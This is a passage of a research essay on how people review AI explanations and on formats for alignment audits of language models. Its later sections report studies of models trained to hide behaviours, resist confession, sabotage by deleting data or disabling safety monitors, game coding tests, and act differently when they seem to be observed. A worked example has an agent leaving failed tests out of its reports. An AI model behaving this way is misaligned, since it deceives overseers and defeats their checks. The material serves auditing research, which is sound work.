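The thinking-first designs helped people resist wrong advice, but people using them still did much worse on those questions than people without an AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the designs also made people do worse when the AI was right. If a quarter of the advice was wrong, the averages imply that people got about 67% of those questions right, compared with 72% when they saw the advice immediately. The designs could still be worthwhile for an overseer who loses more by accepting a bad explanation than by rejecting a good one. People tended to give the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, which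 is another reason not to choose a review process by its ratings.

Vasconcelos (2022) argues in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit, and that an explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking easy enough. In the experiments, people worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze, and the researchers varied how much effort it took people to do the work themselves and how much they gained from it. A drawn path makes a maze solution easy to verify, but a paragraph of reasons may leave the reader with as much work as before.

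This account carries over well to feature explanations. Let p be the chance that an explanation is wrong, d the chance that a check reveals the error, and L the time an overseer would lose by acting on it. Checking saves time on average if it takes less than

p · d · L

If a check catches half of the errors and investigating a wrong explanation wastes an hour, then any check shorter than 12 minutes is worthwhile when 40% of explanations are wrong. But an overseer who thinks that only 5% are wrong will consider any check longer than 1.5 minutes a waste of time. Overtrust can therefore sustain itself, because people see no reason to run the checks that would correct it.

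### Answering first

The three thinking-first designs did not differ detectably in the meal experiment, so it can't show whether answering first works better than waiting. A more recent study suggests that answering first has both a benefit and a danger. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed teams with 16 AI systems. In one part of the game, the people on a team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AI systems with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. They switched from a right answer to an AI's wrong one in only 1.7% of cases.

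These are good results, but the study had no comparison group that saw the AI answers immediately, and the players were experts who wanted to win. Answering first can also make some errors harder to correct. Teams with a wrong first answer overlooked a right answer from an AI only 3.9% of the time overall, but 64.5% of the time when one of the two AI systems gave the same wrong answer.

An overseer who reads only the 20 strongest passages faces the same danger, because the explainer wrote its label from those passages and the label will probably match her reading. She should form her own reading from a random sample instead. Unlike the quiz players, she can also predict whether the feature will fire on a new passage and find out within seconds.

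### How much text to show

In *Explaining Too Much?* (2026), Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues tested whether seeing an AI's reasoning helps people use its answers. In a preregistered experiment, 559 people each answered ten LSAT-style questions with an AI that was right on five of them. One group saw only the AI's answers, another saw its full reasoning before each answer, and a third saw a summary of the reasoning with the answer. The Brier score and discrimination in the table refer to people's confidence in their own final answers.

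| | Answer only | Full reasoning | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| People's own estimate of that number | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.289 | 0.342 | 0.296 |
| Discrimination (0.5 is chance) | 0.586 | 0.562 | 0.587 |

Summaries raised trust without making people more accurate or better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. All three groups had average Brier scores worse than 0.25, the score someone would get by always saying 50%.

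The poor result for full reasoning is harder to interpret. That group used gpt-oss-20b, while the other two used GPT-5. The two models got equally many questions right, but one may have written more persuasively than the other. The interface also hid the AI's answer behind a button for this group, to give people a chance to think first. Nobody had to write down an answer before pressing it, and only about a fifth of the group described working out their own answer and comparing it with the AI's. Giving people a chance to think first may do little unless they have to commit to an answer. Fernandes and colleagues recommend asking people for their own reasoning before they see the AI's, though their experiment didn't test this.

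They also see their results as evidence against the cost-benefit account, because they take it to predict that explanations that take effort to read will reduce overreliance. This seems to misread Vasconcelos's account, which is about the effort of checking the answer. A long chain of reasoning can take a lot of effort to read without making the answer any easier to check.

People may also mistake readability for accuracy. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated DeepSeek R1's long reasoning traces as the hardest to follow and the most frustrating. They found summaries of the same traces easier to understand and considered them more faithful. A summary leaves things out, so it is unlikely to be a more complete record of the reasoning than the original.

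Overseers should be wary of added prose. A paragraph about why "hiding information from someone" is a good label will probably raise trust in the label, even if it is a bad one. Ten passages shown with their activations take about as long to read as a long paragraph, and the activations are measurements that can show that the label is wrong.

### Formats people like and formats they can check

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six ways of laying out an AI's reasoning. Fifty participants, recruited through announcements in university classes, looked for errors the researchers had planted in some of the texts. Four of the formats appear here.

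| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms on correct reasoning | Located the planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer structured formats but check plain steps better. The evidence for the preference is thin, since 26% and 22% of 50 people are only 13 and 11 votes. The false-alarm rates fit 2 errors in 26 judgements for plain steps and 5 in 24 for the series of smaller problems, a difference that could easily be chance.

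The difference in locating errors is more convincing. The figures are consistent with 21 of 22 for plain steps and 12 of 21 for the plan, a gap that would rarely arise by chance. But each participant saw the same problem in all six formats, so finding an error in one could have made the next easier to judge. The texts also differed in wording and length. Immediately after reading, participants also rated plain steps higher for ease of understanding and willingness to rely on them, so mainly the final vote favoured a different format.

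Explanations of features rarely contain chains of reasoning, so the ranking of formats probably doesn't apply to them, but the method does. A card with rows for coverage, exceptions and tests is also a structured format, and people may like it without finding more errors. Researchers who design such a card should plant errors in some copies and count how many readers find them.

### Cues that sway readers

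Gor and colleagues also examined what made quiz players choose one AI explanation over another. They measured 57 properties of each explanation and tested how well each property alone predicted whether the AI was right and whether people chose its answer. The best predictors of a right answer were a language model's ratings of how well the explanation understood the question (76% accuracy) and how coherent its reasoning was (72%). People's choices were easier to predict from quotations (70%), similarity in meaning to the question (66%) and shared words (63%).

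The ratings may have had an unfair advantage, because a language model that knows the answer to a quiz question can rate any explanation that reaches that answer highly. The results are also correlations, so quotations may not have caused anyone to choose an answer. Surface cues weren't always misleading. How well an explanation grounded its claims in evidence was among the best predictors of both correctness and choice, and teams were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer when an explanation cited specific clues from the question.

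The quiz players had the question in front of them and could check a quotation against it. An overseer reading a description of a model's activation often can't do this at a glance, and such descriptions usually get details wrong, including quotations. So each quotation in an explanation should link to the passage it comes from and show the feature's activation there. The overseer will then see immediately if the words aren't in the passage or the feature isn't active on them.

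### Warnings and feedback

An easy way to reduce overtrust would be to tell people about an explanation's limits in advance. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* tested this with 418 people in the UK who judged an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. One group saw almost no examples beforehand, while three others saw examples of confident assessments, uncertain ones or both. A fifth group also saw that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's assessment.

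Only this last group differed with any consistency from the group with the least information, and only in judgements of individual cases. Even there, the difference appeared in about half of the calibration analyses. General trust in the AI, measured by a questionnaire, did not reliably change. Whether the examples showed the AI at its best or worst made no detectable difference.

The set of 15 cases each person saw accounted for about 31% of the variation in the gap between their case-by-case trust and the AI's measured performance. The information given beforehand added about 3 percentage points. The researchers take this as a sign that people noticed how good the assessments were, but part of the effect may be arithmetic. If everyone gave a trust rating of about 70 out of 100 whatever they saw, the gap would still depend on how well the AI did on their cases. The set of cases accounted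 for only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

Participants' calibration did not improve over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because they never learned the right diagnoses. Quiz teams played several rounds and could see how the AI systems did. When the two systems disagreed, the teams' rate of picking the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament, though changes in the questions could explain part of the rise. Teams could also stop an AI from answering on their behalf, but even with this feedback, they did so later than would have been best 73% of the time.

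Even with feedback, explanations can lead people to accept wrong advice, as they did in the study by Bansal and colleagues, where participants learned the right answer after every question. Feedback still seems more promising than a warning, and it is easy to provide for features, since every prediction about what activates a feature can be checked by running the model. No such feedback exists for claims about what the model intends. Any warning should at least be specific enough to test. An overseer can learn where a label fails from "misses about half of the Serbian passages", but not from "labels may be incomplete", which applies to every label.

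### Choosing reviewers

Experience seems to give some protection, as it did in the survey of data scientists, but experts can be selective about the evidence they examine. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists explore a model with one of the tools from the earlier study. On ten questions about the model, novices scored 80.9% and experts 74.2%, with about the same confidence, but with so few people the difference could easily be due to chance. The observations of how they used the charts are more informative. Novices examined every chart, which helped them recall details but put them at risk of relying on the charts too much. Experts started with a hypothesis and looked only at charts relevant to it. An expert who already believes that a feature detects deception may likewise skip the passages about birthday parties.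 A team could have one person read all the evidence and another try to refute the label.

A short test with planted errors would be a better way to choose reviewers than their self-descriptions or their motivation. Self-descriptions are a poor basis for the choice. Naqvi and colleagues dropped a self-rating of AI skills because almost everyone rated themselves highly. In the LSAT experiment, people who said they planned and monitored their own thinking when working with AI overestimated their scores slightly more than others did (a correlation of 0.18). Motivation may matter, since the thinking-first designs in the meal experiment raised the share of fully correct answers when the advice was wrong from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy demanding mental work, and from 3% to 6% among the rest. But both groups gained about equally at picking the right ingredient.

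### A review procedure

Nobody appears to have tested a complete procedure for reviewing feature explanations, but these results suggest one. It should take about five minutes per feature, so it is best reserved for features that a decision depends on.

1. Show the overseer ten random passages from the feature's whole activation range, without the label. Ask her to write down what the feature responds to.
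2. Show her the label, along with any specific limits that tests have found.
3. Show her eight new passages in random order, and tell her that four activate the feature and four are near misses. Ask for the probability that the feature fires on each.
4. Show her the real activations.
5. Let her write two passages that she thinks could prove the label wrong, and run the model on them.
6. Ask her to accept the label, reject it or request more tests, and to state the probability that it is sound.

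Suppose her first ten passages include seven about hiding information, three about surprise parties and none about passwords. She writes "keeping secrets, including kind ones", then sees the label "hiding information from someone". Her predictions might look like this:

| New passage | Her estimate | Does the feature fire? |
|---|---|---|
| He kept the real accounts in a locked drawer | 90% | Yes |
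| She never mentioned the crack to the insurer | 90% | Yes |
| They left the cake next door until Sam arrived | 70% | Yes |
| Reset your password within 24 hours | 10% | Yes |
| She told the insurer about the crack | 20% | No |
| The dog hid behind the shed | 20% | No |
| He flattered the insurer all afternoon | 10% | No |
| They ordered a cake for the office | 10% | No |

Her Brier score is 0.13, about half of what she would get by always saying 50%. Nearly four-fifths of her total penalty comes from the passage about the password, so she uses step 5 to investigate instead of accepting the label on her score alone. She writes "The safe opens with a six-digit code" and "Our encryption keys change every month", and the feature fires on both. She rejects the label as written and asks for one that also covers surprise parties, passwords and encryption.

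She could have seen no passages about passwords, since the ten passages and the four activating test passages together contain none about 14% of the time. If a mistake would have serious consequences, a second overseer should repeat the procedure with new passages, without seeing the first overseer's notes.

Researchers should also include some deliberately wrong labels in each batch and reveal them at the end. This gives reviewers feedback on their decisions as well as their predictions, and reminds them that some labels are wrong. Researchers will need many batches to tell whether a reviewer is good at this, because one who catches four of five planted labels could have a true detection rate anywhere from 28% to 99%. Reviewers will probably dislike the procedure long before then, but researchers should base any changes more on how many bad labels reviewers accept than on their complaints.

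## Choosing formats for an alignment audit

An alignment audit investigates whether a model has undesired goals or behaviours. Most people who use feature explanations already know what they are looking for. An engineer who wants to stop a model from drifting into French can search for features about French, and will soon notice if she has picked the wrong one. But an auditor may have to find a problem that nobody has named, and the evidence may be in only three transcripts out of two thousand. If she finds nothing, she needs to know which parts of the model she didn't examine. At the end she has to give a probability to the people who decide whether to release the model, and they probably won't read the evidence.

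No standard exists for what a rigorous audit involves, according to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* More material doesn't necessarily help auditors. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets as little done as one with none. An SAE with 65,000 features and 20 example passages for each would supply 1.3 million passages.

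### Why auditors look inside the model

Auditors can learn a lot from a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. In *Loss of Oversight* (2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Taylor describes this text as the most informative signal for monitoring but expects pressure on it to grow. In December, AISI published results from its pre-release tests of new models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor this way, although its researchers measured only two imperfect proxies.

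The research group Transluce found that models give slightly more cautious answers when the user appears to work at an AI lab. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they recognised the user, but Jacob Steinhardt, who heads the group, told Krywko that newer ones don't.

An auditor may not need a model's internals when its visible reasoning reveals the problem. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, had a language model audit 163 versions of Llama-3.1-8B, each trained to have a medical bias such as choosing low doses for Asian patients. The more often a version's reasoning mentioned its bias, the better the auditor did with prompts alone (a correlation of 0.79). Tools that use internals had mixed effects. All three that the researchers tried, including labeled SAE features, helped with the race bias, but steering the model towards honesty worsened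 audits of an age bias by 0.21 points on a five-point scale.

In *Pando* (2026), an agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. When the model explained its decisions faithfully, prompting did at least as well as every tool that read its internals. Some of those tools became useful when the model gave no explanation or a misleading one.

Model internals will probably matter more as visible reasoning becomes less informative, but Taylor considers the more advanced tools for reading them too immature for broad safety-critical use. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* also lists interpretable internals among the properties that future models may lack.

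An auditor who uses feature explanations needs different formats at different steps. The following pairings of formats with steps are a judgement based on the evidence in this section and earlier ones, since nobody appears to have tested the full set together.

| Step | Start with | Add before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Labels, and lists of the features most active in the model's own transcripts | Ten random passages for each promising feature |
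| Hypothesis | Full example lists, and descriptions of whole activations | Several possible behaviours, each with a probability |
| Test | Edited prompts, and features turned up or down | Scores broken down by kind of error |
| Report | One claim with a probability | The most incriminating passages, and what the audit did not cover |

### Searching

Suppose an SAE has 65,000 features, and 20 of them matter to the question of whether a model hides information from its users. An auditor searches the labels for words like "conceal" and "secret". The search finds 15 of the 20 and wrongly returns only 0.2% of the rest. That sounds accurate, but 0.2% of 64,980 is about 130, so she gets 145 hits and only one in ten is relevant:

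15 / (15 + 130) ≈ 0.10

Reading a full list of 40 passages for every hit would take nearly ten hours. She could first read ten random passages for each hit, which would take about two hours and 25 minutes. If this step keeps 14 of the 15 relevant features and a fifth of the others, 40 features remain, and 35% of them are relevant. Reading the full lists for those would take another two hours and 40 minutes, so the whole search would take about five hours.

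Sorting the hits by simulation score would be a poor shortcut because it favours features that are easy to describe over features that matter. A label based on the wrong kind of text can also cause an auditor to miss a relevant feature. Wang and colleagues relabeled their SAE features using clinical notes before the audit, and an auditor of a coding agent could do the same with code.

The search also missed five relevant features, and in a real audit she wouldn't know that number. She can estimate it by searching in a second way, for example by running passages about concealment through the model and listing the features that activate on them but not on near misses. Say this finds 12 relevant features, 9 of which the label search had also found. If the two searches are independent, the estimated total is

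15 × 12 / 9 = 20

Together, the two searches found 18 features, so they probably missed about two. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. The true number of missed features is likely higher, because features that are hard to find by one method are often hard to find by the other.

None of this helps an auditor with a problem she hasn't thought of. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested people in this position. Their 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, judged whether a dog-breed classifier was fit for use. Some classifiers relied on an irrelevant signal, such as a text tag, that the researchers had added to the training images. The researchers warned only some participants about such signals.

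Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation or none. Heatmaps showed which parts of an image mattered, concept scores showed how much the classifier relied on concepts chosen in advance, and the third kind showed the most influential training images. The table gives the median recommendation, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
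|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw heatmaps or concept scores rated flawed models a point lower than sound ones. But they still gave the flawed models a 3, the middle of the scale, and a reviewer who gives a 3 hasn't rejected the model. People who saw training images were equally lukewarm about flawed and sound models. Only people who had a warning and saw concept scores rejected the flawed model, and concept scores can reveal a tag only if someone has included tags among the concepts.

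In separate automated tests, heatmaps highlighted the added signal even for models that did not rely on it, so an auditor who suspects a tag may find false evidence that a sound model relies on it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives a more hopeful view of some kinds of explanation. It proposes a way to measure how well any explanation reveals a flaw nobody has named, though this doesn't establish whether a person would notice the flaw. Both papers concern image classifiers, but a label search has the same weakness as concept scores because the auditor has to supply the word.

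To get around this, the auditor can select features by how active they are. She runs the model on a varied set of prompts and reads the labels of the features that are most active, or that are much more active than in an earlier version of the model. In those labels she finds words that she would not have searched for.

### Forming a hypothesis

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested a list of this kind alongside many other tools. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some models flatter every user, some subtly favour Russia's geopolitical interests, and some write code that merely returns the answers a test expects. The researchers instilled each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with 40,000 fictional documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways (14 × 2 × 2 = 56).

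The investigators were AI agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. Every agent could chat with the model it was auditing, and most had one additional tool. Each of the 13 configurations had 16 attempts at each model. At the end of an attempt, the agent named up to ten possible behaviours, and the attempt counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Tool, in addition to chat | Success rate |
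|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with automatic prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with automatic prompts | 53.2% |
| Fixing the start of the reply, with automatic prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without automatic prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The March 2026 blog post by Sheshadri and colleagues gives about 37% for chat alone. The three best tools did not use the model's internals. In text completion, for example, the model continues raw text as if no user were present. A second language model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time, and the agent saw all the responses together. Without these batches of prompts and responses, the same techniques did not improve on chat alone. How the evidence reached the agent evidently mattered more than which technique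 produced it.

The five tools that used internals helped with the easiest group of models, which were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession. On these models, the tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with the stronger training against confession, they averaged three to four points below chat alone. Activation oracles were among the best of the five and beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours in the easiest group. Lists of labeled SAE features helped little with any group.

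Feature lists occasionally made a large difference. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. Agents with chat alone identified this in 1 of 16 attempts. With a feature list they succeeded in 8, because labels about AI governance and regulation prompted them to ask about policy. They succeeded in 14 with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two tools that did not use internals. Sheshadri and colleagues picked this case to show what a tool can do, so it isn't typical.

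Often, the tools surfaced good evidence but the agents failed to draw the right conclusion from it. Sheshadri and colleagues give three reasons, and each has a lesson for how to present explanations.

Agents often didn't use the tools they had. In two thirds of the attempts that offered text completion, the agent never called it. An auditor may likewise never click on a link to a feature's examples, so the examples should appear as soon as she opens the label.

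Noisy evidence also distracted agents from better ideas. Agents given summaries of automated test conversations questioned the model themselves about a third as often as agents with chat alone. They noticed a habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 for the chat-only agents, but noticed a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60. Steering towards honesty often made models report faults they didn't have. An auditor should therefore write down her own suspicions, and test a few of them, before she reads any list of features.

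The hardest part was turning relevant evidence into a specific hypothesis. For a model that cheated on coding tests, the feature list included "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". This was a good clue, but the agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code. The label described only a subject, so the agents had to guess what the model did wrong when that subject came up.

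Weighted alternatives suit this step. For the coding model, an auditor might write "returns the expected test answers without solving the problem, 30%; gives up on hard problems without saying so, 20%; copies published solutions, 10%; none of these, 40%". These percentages are her credences, unlike the shares on the invented feature's card, and she can use them to choose which prompts to try next. A free-text description of an activation can add candidates, although, as Šekrst and Geld point out, the tools that produce such descriptions lack ground truth for the behaviours they are meant to catch.

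It is unclear how far these results apply to people. A person might be less easily distracted than a small language model, or might give up on a long feature list much sooner. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier exercise in which three of four human teams found a hidden objective, and they expect the gap to narrow as agents become more capable. Their scoring was also generous. An auditor who gives readers ten hypotheses, only one of them right, has not helped them more than the label search above.

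The models may have been unusually easy to audit, because narrow training leaves traces in a model's internals that a naturally acquired behaviour might not. Karvonen and colleagues found no benefit on naturally occurring behaviours, even after Claude Fable 5 had spent a night trying to improve how their predictor used the tools.

### Testing the hypothesis

The cheapest test is usually to change one thing in the prompt and run the model again, without examining its internals. In an example from Karvonen and colleagues, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30, so the original names had evidently caused the error. An investigation like this, with 5 to 15 such edits, cost them one or two dollars.

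If the hypothesis is about a feature, the auditor also has to intervene on it. Suppose the invented feature, "keeping information from someone", is strongly active when a coding agent leaves failed tests out of its reports. The auditor takes 12 tasks on which this happened and runs each ten times. The agent leaves out failed tests in 70 of the 120 runs. It does so in 22 with the feature turned off, and in 66 with a comparison feature of similar strength turned off instead. This is good evidence that the feature contributes to the omissions, though it is not evidence that the agent intends to deceive.

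Her confidence should depend on how she found the feature as well as on the test. Assume that a relevant feature passes such a test 90% of the time and an irrelevant one 5% of the time. After the reading described above, 35% of the remaining features were relevant, so for one that passes, the probability is

(0.35 × 0.90) / (0.35 × 0.90 + 0.65 × 0.05) ≈ 0.91

If she had tested a hit straight from the label search, where one in ten hits is relevant, the same result would have made her about 67% confident that it was relevant. An auditor who forgets to account for the search and starts from 50% would report 95% in both cases.

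The error breakdown on the score card shows that the feature also activates on passwords, so she should check whether any of the 12 tasks involved them. A capable model might also learn to mislead tools that read its internals, so no important conclusion should rest on one such tool alone.

### Keeping rare evidence in view

A report has to be short, and shortening it can remove the most important evidence. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, saw this happen in a test with a human auditor. They prepared five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three had learned to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or disabling a safety monitor, and two were benign. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts from some 700 starting instructions, then scored and summarised them. The auditor, Sam Bowman, who has a similar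 role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

He classified all five models correctly, giving each saboteur a more than 97% chance of trying to sabotage the company and each benign model less than 50%. Coin flips would also get all five right one time in 32, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

The automated agent's overall summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. For the other two, individual transcripts contained clear sabotage and even explicit statements of the aim, and the agent had almost always flagged those transcripts correctly. It lost this information when it combined thousands of transcripts. Bowman recovered it by reading the highest-scoring ones.

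An average score can easily hide rare sabotage. If 20 of 2,100 transcripts contain sabotage and score 9 for misbehaviour, and the rest average 2, the overall average is 2.07. The difference would be easy to miss, particularly since the benign models in this test also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. But a list of the 20 highest-scoring transcripts would contain all the sabotage.

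Bowman's evidence came from what the models wrote and did, including their reasoning, not from explanations of features. It still suggests a risk for labels and scores, which also compress many observations into one phrase or number. A feature's label might be right for 995 of 1,000 passages but leave out the five in which the model disables a monitor, and those five would barely change a single score. An auditor should therefore include the extreme cases with any label or score she passes on.

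These saboteurs were overt, and Treutlein and colleagues expect that a model that deliberately does only slightly worse work would be much harder to catch. No single transcript would reveal the sabotage, so auditors might still have to compare the model's average performance across many tasks. Bowman also missed some evidence during the test. When the researchers had one saboteur complete the phrase "The next time I'm deployed", it continued with a plan to insert vulnerabilities, which he had not found. An audit report should list the methods the auditor tried, so that readers can see what was left out.

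### A template for reporting a finding

People who act on a report need to know what its probabilities mean. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor uses a fixed scale on which "likely" means a 55 to 75% chance. A number is better, because a release manager can compare it with the threshold at which she would act. The auditor should attach the number to one claim, since "90% confident in these findings" leaves unclear what the 90% applies to.

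Here is a possible template, filled in for the invented feature.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Layer 20, feature 4117 contributes to the coding agent leaving failed tests out of its reports |
| Kind of claim | Effect on the output. The audit did not establish intention |
| Probability | 90% |
| How the auditor found it | One of 145 hits in a label search; one of 40 left after reading ten passages for each |
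| Main evidence | Omissions in 70 of 120 runs normally, 22 with the feature off, 66 with a comparison feature off |
| Passages to read | The five most incriminating transcripts, and five random ones in which the feature was active |
| Evidence against | The feature was inactive in 3 of the 12 original omissions |
| Other explanations | Four of the 12 tasks involved passwords, which also activate the feature |
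| Not covered | Tasks in languages other than English; sessions longer than an hour; an estimated two relevant features that neither search found |
| What would change the estimate | The same experiment on 20 new tasks without passwords |
| Second reader | Gave 80% after reading the passages without seeing the first auditor's estimate |

An auditor can easily leave out the field for how she found the feature, but readers need it to judge the probability. If she tested 40 features and reports the only one that passed, readers should know about the other 39. If irrelevant features pass 5% of the time, about two of 40 would pass even if none were relevant.

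Many readers will see only one line of the report, so that line should state the claim, its probability and the most important gap in the evidence. For example: "Feature 4117 probably (90%) contributes to the agent omitting failed tests, but we have not tested this outside English or in long sessions."
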